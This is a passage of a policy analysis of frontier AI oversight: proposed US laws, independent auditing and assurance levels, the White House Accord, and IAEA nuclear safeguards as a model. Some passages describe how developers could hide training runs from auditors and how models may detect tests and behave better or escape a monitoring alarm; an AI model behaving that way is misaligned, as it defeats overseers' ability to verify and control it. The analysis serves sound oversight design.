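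*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a policy blueprint that OpenAI published in June, makes a case for government testers. The blueprint relied on private assessors, most of whom would have to start from scratch. The paper suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover. But it warns that a requirement to test models before release is only as effective as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model.

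After its troubles in 2026, CAISI was in poor condition to take on that work. Government testers' main advantage over private ones is that they do not need a developer's goodwill to stay in business, but politicians can pressure them. Licensed private organisations would be less exposed to pressure from the White House. But if developers can choose among them, a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one, and the government may not notice until a model causes harm.

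### Evidence, notice and appeal

The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also give the secretary emergency powers, which Jacobs's office says are meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That test for emergency powers is more demanding than the one Commerce had to meet when it used export controls against Anthropic in June.

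The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the draft's other measures would not begin for 18 months. If the safety standards are among the delayed measures, the secretary could stop a model for more than a year before an official standard existed. The developer would then have to argue about what "serious and immediate" means, perhaps without seeing the tests behind the order.

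The sponsors have announced little about appeals. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises "due process" but does not explain what notice a developer would get, how quickly it could reply or who would hear its case. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not cover notice or appeal for any of the three proposals. Unless Congress exempted the new powers from the Administrative Procedure Act, as it did with export controls, a developer would already have better recourse than Anthropic had in June, because a judge could review whether the evidence supported the order.

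### What METR wants developers to share

METR's October 2026 proposals concern what an evaluator needs, which the two state laws barely address. The table compares the proposals with the state laws and includes some of the information METR received for its pilot.

| What METR has asked for or used | What California and New York require |
|---|---|
| Private interviews with staff | Nothing for evaluators; California protects some employees who go to officials |
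| Prompt publication by the evaluator | A report by the developer, no later than release |
| Disclosure of redactions | The developer must describe and justify redactions in its own documents |
| Disclosure of limits on access | A summary of how far evaluators took part |
| Raw reasoning, and details of internal use and monitoring | A public description of how the developer manages internal risk; confidential summaries of its assessments |

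A developer can read the phrase "extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" as a request for a list of names. New York's office has the power to ask for more information, and could use it to require the number of days each evaluator had, the type of access, and whether the developer could veto the evaluator's report. These facts would let readers distinguish a few days of testing from several weeks of work with internal data, without revealing how a model works.

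### Developers' objections on secrecy and cost

Developers object that disclosure could help their competitors, as Anthropic did when it defended its redactions to METR's November report. This objection is weak against the state laws, which require summaries, allow redactions and keep incident reports confidential. It is stronger against placing government evaluators inside every company, because a leak from those evaluators could expose several developers at once.

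The direct cost of the state laws should also be modest for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, many of which already publish frameworks and system cards. Delay would probably cost them more. The industry's complaint about the 90-day review in the draft of Executive Order 14409 would apply equally to MONITOR's approvals. Following different rules in each state also adds costs, which the original FRONTIER Act was partly meant to prevent. The industry seems to accept some disclosure. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits.

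Developers and safety advocates disagree more about when the government should be able to stop a model. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that the bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law.

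Six weeks later Dario Amodei outlined legislation that went considerably further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his outline included risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests, a government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators with "employee-like access". He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Such a law would impose some of the burdens Anthropic has already accepted voluntarily on its competitors.

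### California's next proposals

California may act before Congress. It passed several more AI safety laws in autumn 2026, and Governor Newsom then recommended giving the state powers much closer to the European Commission's. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could order a model shut down in an emergency, put every major developer under continuing oversight by independent evaluators, and cap the computing power a company devotes to automated AI research. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

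Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If President Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A federal law he opposed would therefore need dozens of Republican votes, and Celeste Maloy is so far the only Republican sponsor of any of the three proposals.

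## A proposal for independent audits, and the White House Accord

California's plan and two of the bills in Congress would have independent organisations check frontier developers, but no established profession yet does this work. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, describes what such a profession could look like. Its lead author is Miles Brundage of AVERI, an AI evaluation organisation. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if developers adopted the proposal.

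The proposal defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, such as the law, industry best practice and the developer's own policies. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information, so testing only the public product does not count as an audit. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. California's and New York's laws do not cover social harms.

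### Why audit the whole company

An auditor can be right about a model and still be wrong about the company that made it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the flagship product, while a riskier model runs inside the company or at a particular customer.
- Staff connect the model to a new tool or loosen a filter after the audit, so the findings no longer apply.
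- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, for instance when a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests.
- The public product is secure but the stored weights are not, and a thief who has the weights can run the model without any of the product's filters.

The auditor therefore has to examine the company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. A large amount of unexplained computing might mean the company has trained a model it has not disclosed. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what pressure they were under, helps the auditor decide how far to trust it. An audit can still be narrow, as long as the report explains what the audit left out.

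### Four levels of assurance

The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how much confidence they justify. The similarly named access levels AL1 to AL3, which Charnock and colleagues proposed the same month, describe only what an evaluator can see. The costs below are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels were based on the assumption that developers and funders would soon invest heavily in the methods.

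| Level | Duration | Main access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
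| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a developer claims that every model it uses, inside or outside the company, first passed a test for dangerous hacking ability. At AAL-1, an auditor might spend three weeks with the newest model and report that it found no evidence of such ability. The auditor would have to trust the company that staff ran the test before they used the model, and that no other models exist. The developer could easily deceive the auditor by leaving a model off the list.

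At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the developer's tests, reads the release records, interviews staff, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. It can conclude that the developer followed its own rule for this release. It would probably catch carelessness or a team that reported only its best results. But it assumes that the records it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret training run or a well-planned fraud.

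An AAL-3 auditor watches major decisions as the company makes them and compares the company's computing records with the models it has declared. The auditor can then conclude that there was no undisclosed training run above an agreed size and that every declared model passed the test. The company could still fool the auditor by tampering with the monitoring equipment or the chips.

At AAL-4, auditors assume that the developer is trying to cheat. They take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing. They can vouch for the claim even if the developer is determined and well funded, though a new method of evasion might still escape them. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes this standard from arms control and suggests that an AI agreement between the United States and China might need it.

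The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's embedded team at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2, because it can talk to staff and use internal tools. The team cannot reach AAL-3 while Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models.

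### Lessons from Enron and Boeing

The proposed audits would resemble financial audits. Financial auditors read a company's confidential records and publish an opinion that investors can rely on without seeing the records themselves. Management prepares the accounts and the auditor checks them, much as an AI auditor would check a developer's system card. Financial auditors also distinguish error from fraud, which is harder to find because someone is hiding it.

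The failures of financial auditors are just as relevant. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen could have lost both fees if an audit angered Enron. Andersen also audited arrangements that it had helped to design. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act restricted the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audited, but companies still paid their own auditors. US inspectors have since kept finding auditors who followed checklists mechanically and risked missing larger problems.

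*Frontier AI Auditing* also draws on aviation. The American regulator had let Boeing itself certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX, and 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The proposal therefore does not count a company's internal audit team as independent, even if the team is separate from the people who build the product.

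### Who pays and oversees the auditors

To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and make them wait before moving between audit firms and AI developers. Audit firms would have to keep consulting separate from auditing and disclose their financial ties. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor.

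The proposal also calls for auditors to avoid depending on any one client. Other professions often see a risk once a single client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. That limit is hard to meet with only about five frontier developers, since even an auditor that worked for all five and charged them equally would get 20% of its fees from each. According to the proposal, AI auditors may therefore need a higher limit or clients outside frontier AI.

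Even with these rules, a developer could replace an auditor whose findings it disliked. Having someone else pay the auditor would address this more directly, and the proposal lists insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a regulator-run fund as possible sources. Insurers are promising because they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk. But there is little evidence on how well any of these arrangements works. The proposal calls for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026, but does not choose a funding source, so it only partly addresses the main failure of client-paid audits.

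That deadline has almost arrived and the question is still open. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article, quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who asked who pays for evaluators' work and said they need a viable business model. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture's position is uncomfortably similar to Andersen's at Enron, although this doesn't prove that Accenture will be lenient.

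The auditors also need oversight. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar nonprofit for AI. Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also have a second team repeat an audit with the same access to see whether both teams reach the same conclusion. A nonprofit could pay more than a government agency, which would help it recruit people who understand the technology. Until legislators create such a body, pressure would have to come from customers, investors and insurers.

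Auditors face legal risks too. A developer might sue if an honest report caused its share price to fall, and fear of a lawsuit could lead a small nonprofit to avoid auditing the riskiest models. The proposal would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, but not so broadly that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when an audited model causes harm.

The staff shortage may take longest to fix. In January the proposal estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on testing the safety of frontier AI. Apollo Research had roughly 15 to 20 employees, so unless it has grown a lot since, the six people it promised OpenAI for four months are around a third of its staff. The proposal suggests training academics and graduate students, and letting specialists work under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. Recent employees of AI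 companies could do narrow technical jobs under the same arrangement.

### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

An auditor sometimes needs to check a fact about a model that the developer wants to keep secret. The simplest solutions rely on people. The auditor can work on site, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, or several auditors can each see a different part of the secret. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", whose members can read confidential files but take no part in decisions where they could exploit what they read. These methods work now, but they require the developer to trust the people involved.

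A secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that keeps data hidden while the chip works on it, reduces the need for trust. The developer supplies the model, the auditor supplies the test questions, and only the agreed result comes out. The developer keeps its weights secret, and the auditor keeps the questions secret so that nobody can train the model on them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI on Nvidia's H100 chips. The trials used only small, non-commercial systems, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the method has to become much more efficient before it can handle frontier models.

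A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove a statement about its model while revealing nothing else. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights that would no longer match if anyone changed them. It then runs an agreed calculation on the model, such as scoring its answers to a test, and produces a mathematical proof that the model behind the commitment gave that result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, but it can't show that the test was a good one. Researchers are working on such proofs for properties including privacy and fairness, but the proofs still take too much computation for practical use at scale.

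Claims about training are harder to check because the developer might have trained a second model in secret. "Proof of training" methods, which are still being researched, are meant to confirm that a developer used its computing power as it described. An auditor can then compare the total capacity of the developer's chips with the training runs it has declared, and the unexplained remainder limits the size of any hidden model. That limit can be loose. If a company's chips could perform 10²⁷ calculations in a given period and its records accounted for 99% of them, the remaining 1% would be 10²⁵, enough to train a model at the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

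After an audit, the auditor needs to know whether the system has changed. The auditor could send test prompts to the public product and compare the answers, but researchers do not yet know how reliably this detects altered weights. They know even less about whether it would detect a new filter or new standing instructions. Another option is a data diode, a one-way connection through which a data centre could keep reporting that it was still running the audited model. Because nothing can travel back through the diode, an attacker could not use it to send commands to the machines.

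### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that gave outside auditors a formal role. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

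The Accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. The company also works with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the problems they find are fixed.

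The Accord is not legally enforceable. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), contrasts this light approach with the June order, under which the government examines models before release.

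The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force. SpaceX attended in place of xAI; Elon Musk runs both. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, report the dates:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
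| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies may feel some pressure anyway. Emil Michael, who attended as a vice chair of the task force, has already talked about using export controls again on companies that don't cooperate.

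The deadlines are in an awkward order because companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor could usefully spend that month criticising the draft standards, but only if the company shares them.

Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators when the White House set the dates. Anthropic mentioned its Accord pledge when it announced METR's access in October, and named SecureBio and Accenture as its other evaluators. OpenAI presented its four November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, which thezvi finds plausible. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had until the end of the month to hire auditors.

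Professional auditors would like stricter rules. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells assessments of AI systems, asked who would audit the AI auditors, and the headline of Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the gap a "giant loophole". *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor on Federal News Network, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both auditors would benefit commercially from rules that favour established firms, but their concern is justified because a company can satisfy the December deadline with a cheap, shallow audit.

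### If the company and its auditor disagree

None of the Accord's four layers covers what happens when an auditor finds that a control has failed and the company insists that it works. The board committee would receive both sides' reports and presumably decide. Its members are directors of the company, and the Accord doesn't require them to tell the government or the public about the dispute. An auditor that lost the argument could publish its view only if its contract allowed it.

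*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a fuller procedure. The company could correct factual errors in a draft and respond to the conclusions before the auditor finalises them, and the record should include the company's objections and how the auditor dealt with them. If they still disagreed, an arbitrator could decide. An independent mediator would quickly settle disputes about access. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference").

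Such a procedure could have helped OpenAI and Apollo in December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised and had limited the assessment to part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while the two sides were still negotiating. Chen said that evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

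Neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The safety group Nightingale thinks the access is insufficient and that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would be honest, but it would leave the public without an answer to the question Apollo set out to investigate. It would also let OpenAI say that it had hired an auditor by the deadline.

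### How well tests predict behaviour in use

Even an auditor with full access may not know how a model will behave outside its tests. Ajeya Cotra of METR and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research have both raised this problem, and *Frontier AI Auditing*, which has co-authors from several evaluation groups, also acknowledges it. Most tests examine a single use of a system, while some harms develop over long use. Developers have also swapped in weaker models during busy periods without telling the testers, who may then have measured the wrong model. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, raises the concern that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

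If an auditor runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A product that handles a million similar tasks a day could still fail on almost 1,000 of them. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. If the model detects tests and behaves better during them, running more of the same tests will not help.

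An audit opinion should state which version of the model the auditor examined, under what conditions and at what level of assurance. Under the proposal, an opinion would also lapse when the developer changes something important, such as the model's safety settings. Readers might still take a favourable opinion as a guarantee. Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap". The public thinks an audit rules out fraud, but the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance.

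Under the Accord, auditors answer a narrower question than whether a model is safe, and one they are better able to answer. If a company has an alarm for unauthorised connections to the internet, the auditor can make such a connection, see whether the alarm sounds, and repeat the test after every update. The auditor will have much more trouble judging whether the model would ever try to connect, or would find a way out that the alarm does not cover.

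## Nuclear safeguards and the use of intelligence supplied by states

*Frontier AI Auditing* bases its strictest audits on arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, known as safeguards. The agency has had to allow for cheating for decades, and has also had to decide how far to trust intelligence that one member supplies against another.

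### From declaration to inspection

A state with a safeguards agreement first declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The model for these agreements, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), then requires the state to keep accounts of the material and report every change. Inspectors compare the reports with each plant's records and take their own measurements and samples. They may also seal or film stored material to tell whether anyone has moved it since their last visit.

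The accounts work much like a shop's stocktake. Suppose a plant reports these figures for its plutonium over a year:

| Entry | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Measured at the start | 60 kg |
| Received | 25 kg |
| Shipped out | 30 kg |
| Amount that should remain | 55 kg |
| Measured at the end | 52 kg |
| Material unaccounted for | 3 kg |

The missing 3 kg may be stuck in pipes or stolen, or the scales may be imprecise. If the measurements together are accurate to within 1 kg, imprecision is an unlikely explanation. If they are accurate only to within 5 kg, there may be nothing missing. The agency therefore has to give the limits of accuracy along with the amount.

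To judge how much a gap matters, the agency uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* lists the current values as 8 kg for plutonium and, for uranium enriched to 20% or more, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. For less enriched uranium, the value is 75 kg of uranium-235. The plant's 3 kg is less than half a significant quantity, though three years of gaps that size would exceed one. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the attacks of June 2025. That contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

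Inspectors also pursue much smaller gaps. In August 2011 they measured natural uranium at an Iranian laboratory and found 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg that the operator had declared. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, so the shortfall contained around 0.14 kg of it. The agency still asked Iran for an explanation. Accounting is less useful in very large plants, where seals and cameras matter more. In a plant that handles 5,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 50 kg, or about six significant quantities.

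On routine inspections, inspectors can visit only agreed "strategic points". They usually give between a day's and a week's notice, though they can make some visits unannounced. If a state's information is inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which may cover other places, but only if the state agrees. If the state refuses, the agency can turn to its 35-government Board of Governors, which can call on the state to act without delay.

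None of this helps much with a plant that the state never declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it had a safeguards agreement in force. The IAEA recounts that after the discovery of that programme and the dispute with North Korea, the Board approved a Model Additional Protocol in May 1997 so that inspectors could look for undeclared material and activities. A state that accepts the protocol declares more of its nuclear industry, including some research and equipment manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places to resolve questions, usually at 24 hours' notice. But states choose whether to join. Iran applied the protocol provisionally from December 2003 until February 2006.

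### North Korea's plutonium, 1992–1993

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not come into force until April 1992. That May it declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Hans Blix, director of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), later told the UN Security Council what inspectors had found in samples of this plutonium and of the waste from separating it (IAEA, 1993).

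The make-up of used fuel depends on its history in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match, but North Korea's did not. Blix compared them to two gloves from different pairs. The mismatch implied that there was plutonium North Korea had not declared and waste the inspectors had not seen. The analyses suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms, so nobody could tell how close it came to 8 kg.

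The waste was easier to look for. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. According to the United Nations, the United States gave the agency satellite images of two structures of the kind that usually store such waste. Agency officials had visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Images taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping now hid. At the other site, the images showed that a waste store was being covered with earth, the road had been removed and trees had been planted. The agency did not treat every suspicion as proof. That same September, its officials visited another site, decided that it was unrelated to nuclear work, and stopped pursuing it.

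North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at the two sites, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records the agency's reply that its own samples and North Korea's own statements had raised the doubts and that, given those doubts, it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. The agency added that military equipment did not exempt a site from inspection, but it offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, similar to managed access in chemical weapons inspections.

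On 9 February 1993, after informal requests had failed, the agency formally asked for a special inspection, the first time it had done so for an undeclared site. It named the two places and attached a list of the inconsistencies. Later that month the Board met in closed session and saw the images. A speaker in an oral history published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, recalled that the agency had never before given the Board such a presentation about a particular state.

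The Board backed the request without a vote. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty and accused agency officials of joining a plot against the country. On 1 April, 51 days after the formal request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

The Board found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, and that North Korea was breaking its agreement by refusing access. It did not have to prove that North Korea was building a bomb. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company. But the referral did not get inspectors into the two buildings. By December 1993 they had carried out no inspections since September, according to the IAEA, and safeguards on the declared plants had deteriorated too. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

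### Iran and the disputed documents

Inspectors used satellite images to choose where to look in North Korea. Much of the evidence in the Iran case consisted of documents from an intelligence service, so the International Atomic Energy Agency had to decide whether they were genuine.

A member state made the documents known to the IAEA in 2005. They ran to more than a thousand pages and included letters, engineering drawings and videos. They described work on uranium conversion (the "green salt" project), tests of high explosives, and the redesign of a missile's re-entry vehicle to carry a new payload. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2011) explains how the agency checked the documents. The agency met the supplying state several times and questioned it about its forensic tests and its sources. It also compared the documents with information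 from more than ten other states, satellite images, publications, interviews and its own inspection results.

One lead concerned a foreign expert who, according to a member state, had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. The agency had strong indications that he had helped Iran develop a system for setting off explosives. It confirmed through three separate routes, including a meeting with him, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. His stated purpose was to help make nanodiamonds. The agency judged the whole body of information "overall, credible" because the technical details, people, organisations and dates were consistent.

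Consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because several states may have relied on the same intelligence and a competent forger would use real names and dates. The interviews and other material that the agency collected itself are more persuasive because they did not come from the accusers, though proof that the expert was in Iran does not establish what he did there.

Between February and May 2008 the agency shared information from the collection with Iran, including some documents. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment. It accepted that some of the people, places and organisations were real, but called the documents forged and concentrated on faults in their form and format. In September Iran was still asking for originals, or even copies. In his *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, ElBaradei (2008) responded by appealing to the states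 that had supplied the documents, which suggests that the agency could not simply hand them over.

A year later Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote that the United States had never provided original documents because it had no authentic ones, and that the matter was "closed", according to The Financial Express' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*. In the letter, which the IAEA circulated, Iran also complained that agency staff had presented only one side of the case in a technical briefing.

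A dispute over one letter shows why Iran wanted the originals. The agency's copy carried handwritten notes that mentioned people named elsewhere in the collection. Soltanieh told Inter Press Service that he had shown the agency's team the original, which had no notes, and that the team accepted it as authentic. The notes could still be genuine, because someone inside the programme could have written them on a copy. To find out whether they were forged, an investigator would need to know who had held the copy and how the supplying state obtained it, which intelligence services try hard to hide.

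The agency gave its fullest answer in November 2011, in an annex that the Board made public ten days later. The agency described many of Iran's replies as imprecise, slow or contradictory. Iran had acknowledged developing fast detonators, for example, but had not explained why it needed them. The agency concluded that Iran had carried out activities relevant to a nuclear explosive under a structured programme until the end of 2003, and that some might have continued.

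The annex also supports part of Iran's complaint. In May 2008 the agency could not show Iran the connection between the alleged uranium work and the alleged warhead work. The agency saw documents establishing that connection only later, so Iran's 117-page reply addressed an incomplete case. But Iran had not discussed the subject substantively with the agency since August 2008, and it could have explained the detonators without seeing the original documents.

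Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that the Board referred Iran to the Security Council again in September 2026, and that as of 19 November Iran had still not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

### How a state can contest a finding

The agency needs the state's consent to appoint each inspector. If the state objects, even after the appointment, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals would obstruct inspections, the Board considers what to do. The state can also send its own officials with the inspectors, provided that this does not delay the inspectors.

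After an inspection, the agency must tell the state its results and conclusions. The state can ask the Board to consider any question about how the agreement applies and take part in the discussion. The Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it before acting on a finding that the agency cannot verify the state's material. North Korea had the list of inconsistencies for seven weeks before the Board ruled. By contrast, in June 2026 Anthropic had to stop serving foreign users as soon as it received a letter that gave no reasons.

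If negotiation fails, either side can take a dispute to arbitration. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If one side does not appoint an arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one, so a reluctant party cannot block the case. The tribunal's decisions are binding.

However, arbitrators cannot review a Board finding that the agency is unable to verify a state's material, or any action the Board takes as a result. The Board can also demand urgent action while another dispute is still in arbitration. North Korea could in principle have asked arbitrators whether the agency needed to see the two sites, but it would still have had to admit the inspectors in the meantime. The arbitrators also could not have overturned the finding that led to the referral.

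The Board makes the agency's final decision on the most serious findings, and it is separate from the inspectors. Anthropic could not count on a separate reviewer when its only administrative remedy was to ask the Commerce Department to reconsider. The Board's members, however, are governments with their own interests. The United States supplied the images of North Korea and also sat on the Board that judged them, which few courts would allow. Still, no member forced a vote on the February or March resolutions.

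The public sees little of this in an ordinary year. The agency may share what it learns from inspections only with the Board and with staff who need it, and it needs a state's consent to publish even summaries of that state's nuclear material. If a plant's design is particularly sensitive, inspectors can study it on the state's premises without taking a copy. These rules resemble the terms AI developers have sought. But the IAEA's inspectors answer to a board of governments that can read the confidential details, whereas METR could not show its redacted evidence about Anthropic to any outside authority.

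### Can an inspector measure a model?

Nuclear accounting depends on two facts: plutonium that leaves one store has to be somewhere else, and a careful laboratory gets the same result from a sample whether or not the state is cheating. By contrast, testers have to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and a more skilful tester might always find more. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. METR's two estimates of the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete differed by a factor of more than 20, whereas the discrepancy at the Iranian laboratory was 7%.

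Theft is also harder to detect, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, whereas stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short. An inspector could find every declared model where it should be and not know that a rival had a copy.

Computing power resembles nuclear material more closely. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests checking a company's chips against its declared training runs, which is much like checking North Korea's waste against its plutonium. But finding a secret training run would not show whether the resulting model was dangerous. Any limit on computing power would also need regular revision, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, whereas a bomb still needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1972.

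The agency's experience with intelligence is easier to apply. If a government secretly learns of a prompt that gets dangerous help from a model, a tester can check by running the prompt, as the IAEA hoped to do by sampling at the two Korean sites. Anthropic did roughly this with the Amazon report once it knew the technique. An intercepted message about a hidden training run would be more like the Iranian documents. The developer would want to see the original, and the government would worry about exposing its source. The tester could treat the message as a reason to inspect the developer's computing records, and base its finding on those records.

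### An "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others have suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for international oversight of AI. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) presents the idea mainly as a way to enforce an agreement. If governments agreed to restrict some kinds of AI development, each would want to know that the others were complying. Scientists from many countries could inspect on everyone's behalf, and governments might believe them more readily than a rival's intelligence service. The body could also set safety standards and pass on information in an emergency, as the IAEA does after a nuclear accident. One proposal would confine the most dangerous research to a joint international laboratory, so inspectors would have to look for secret projects everywhere else.

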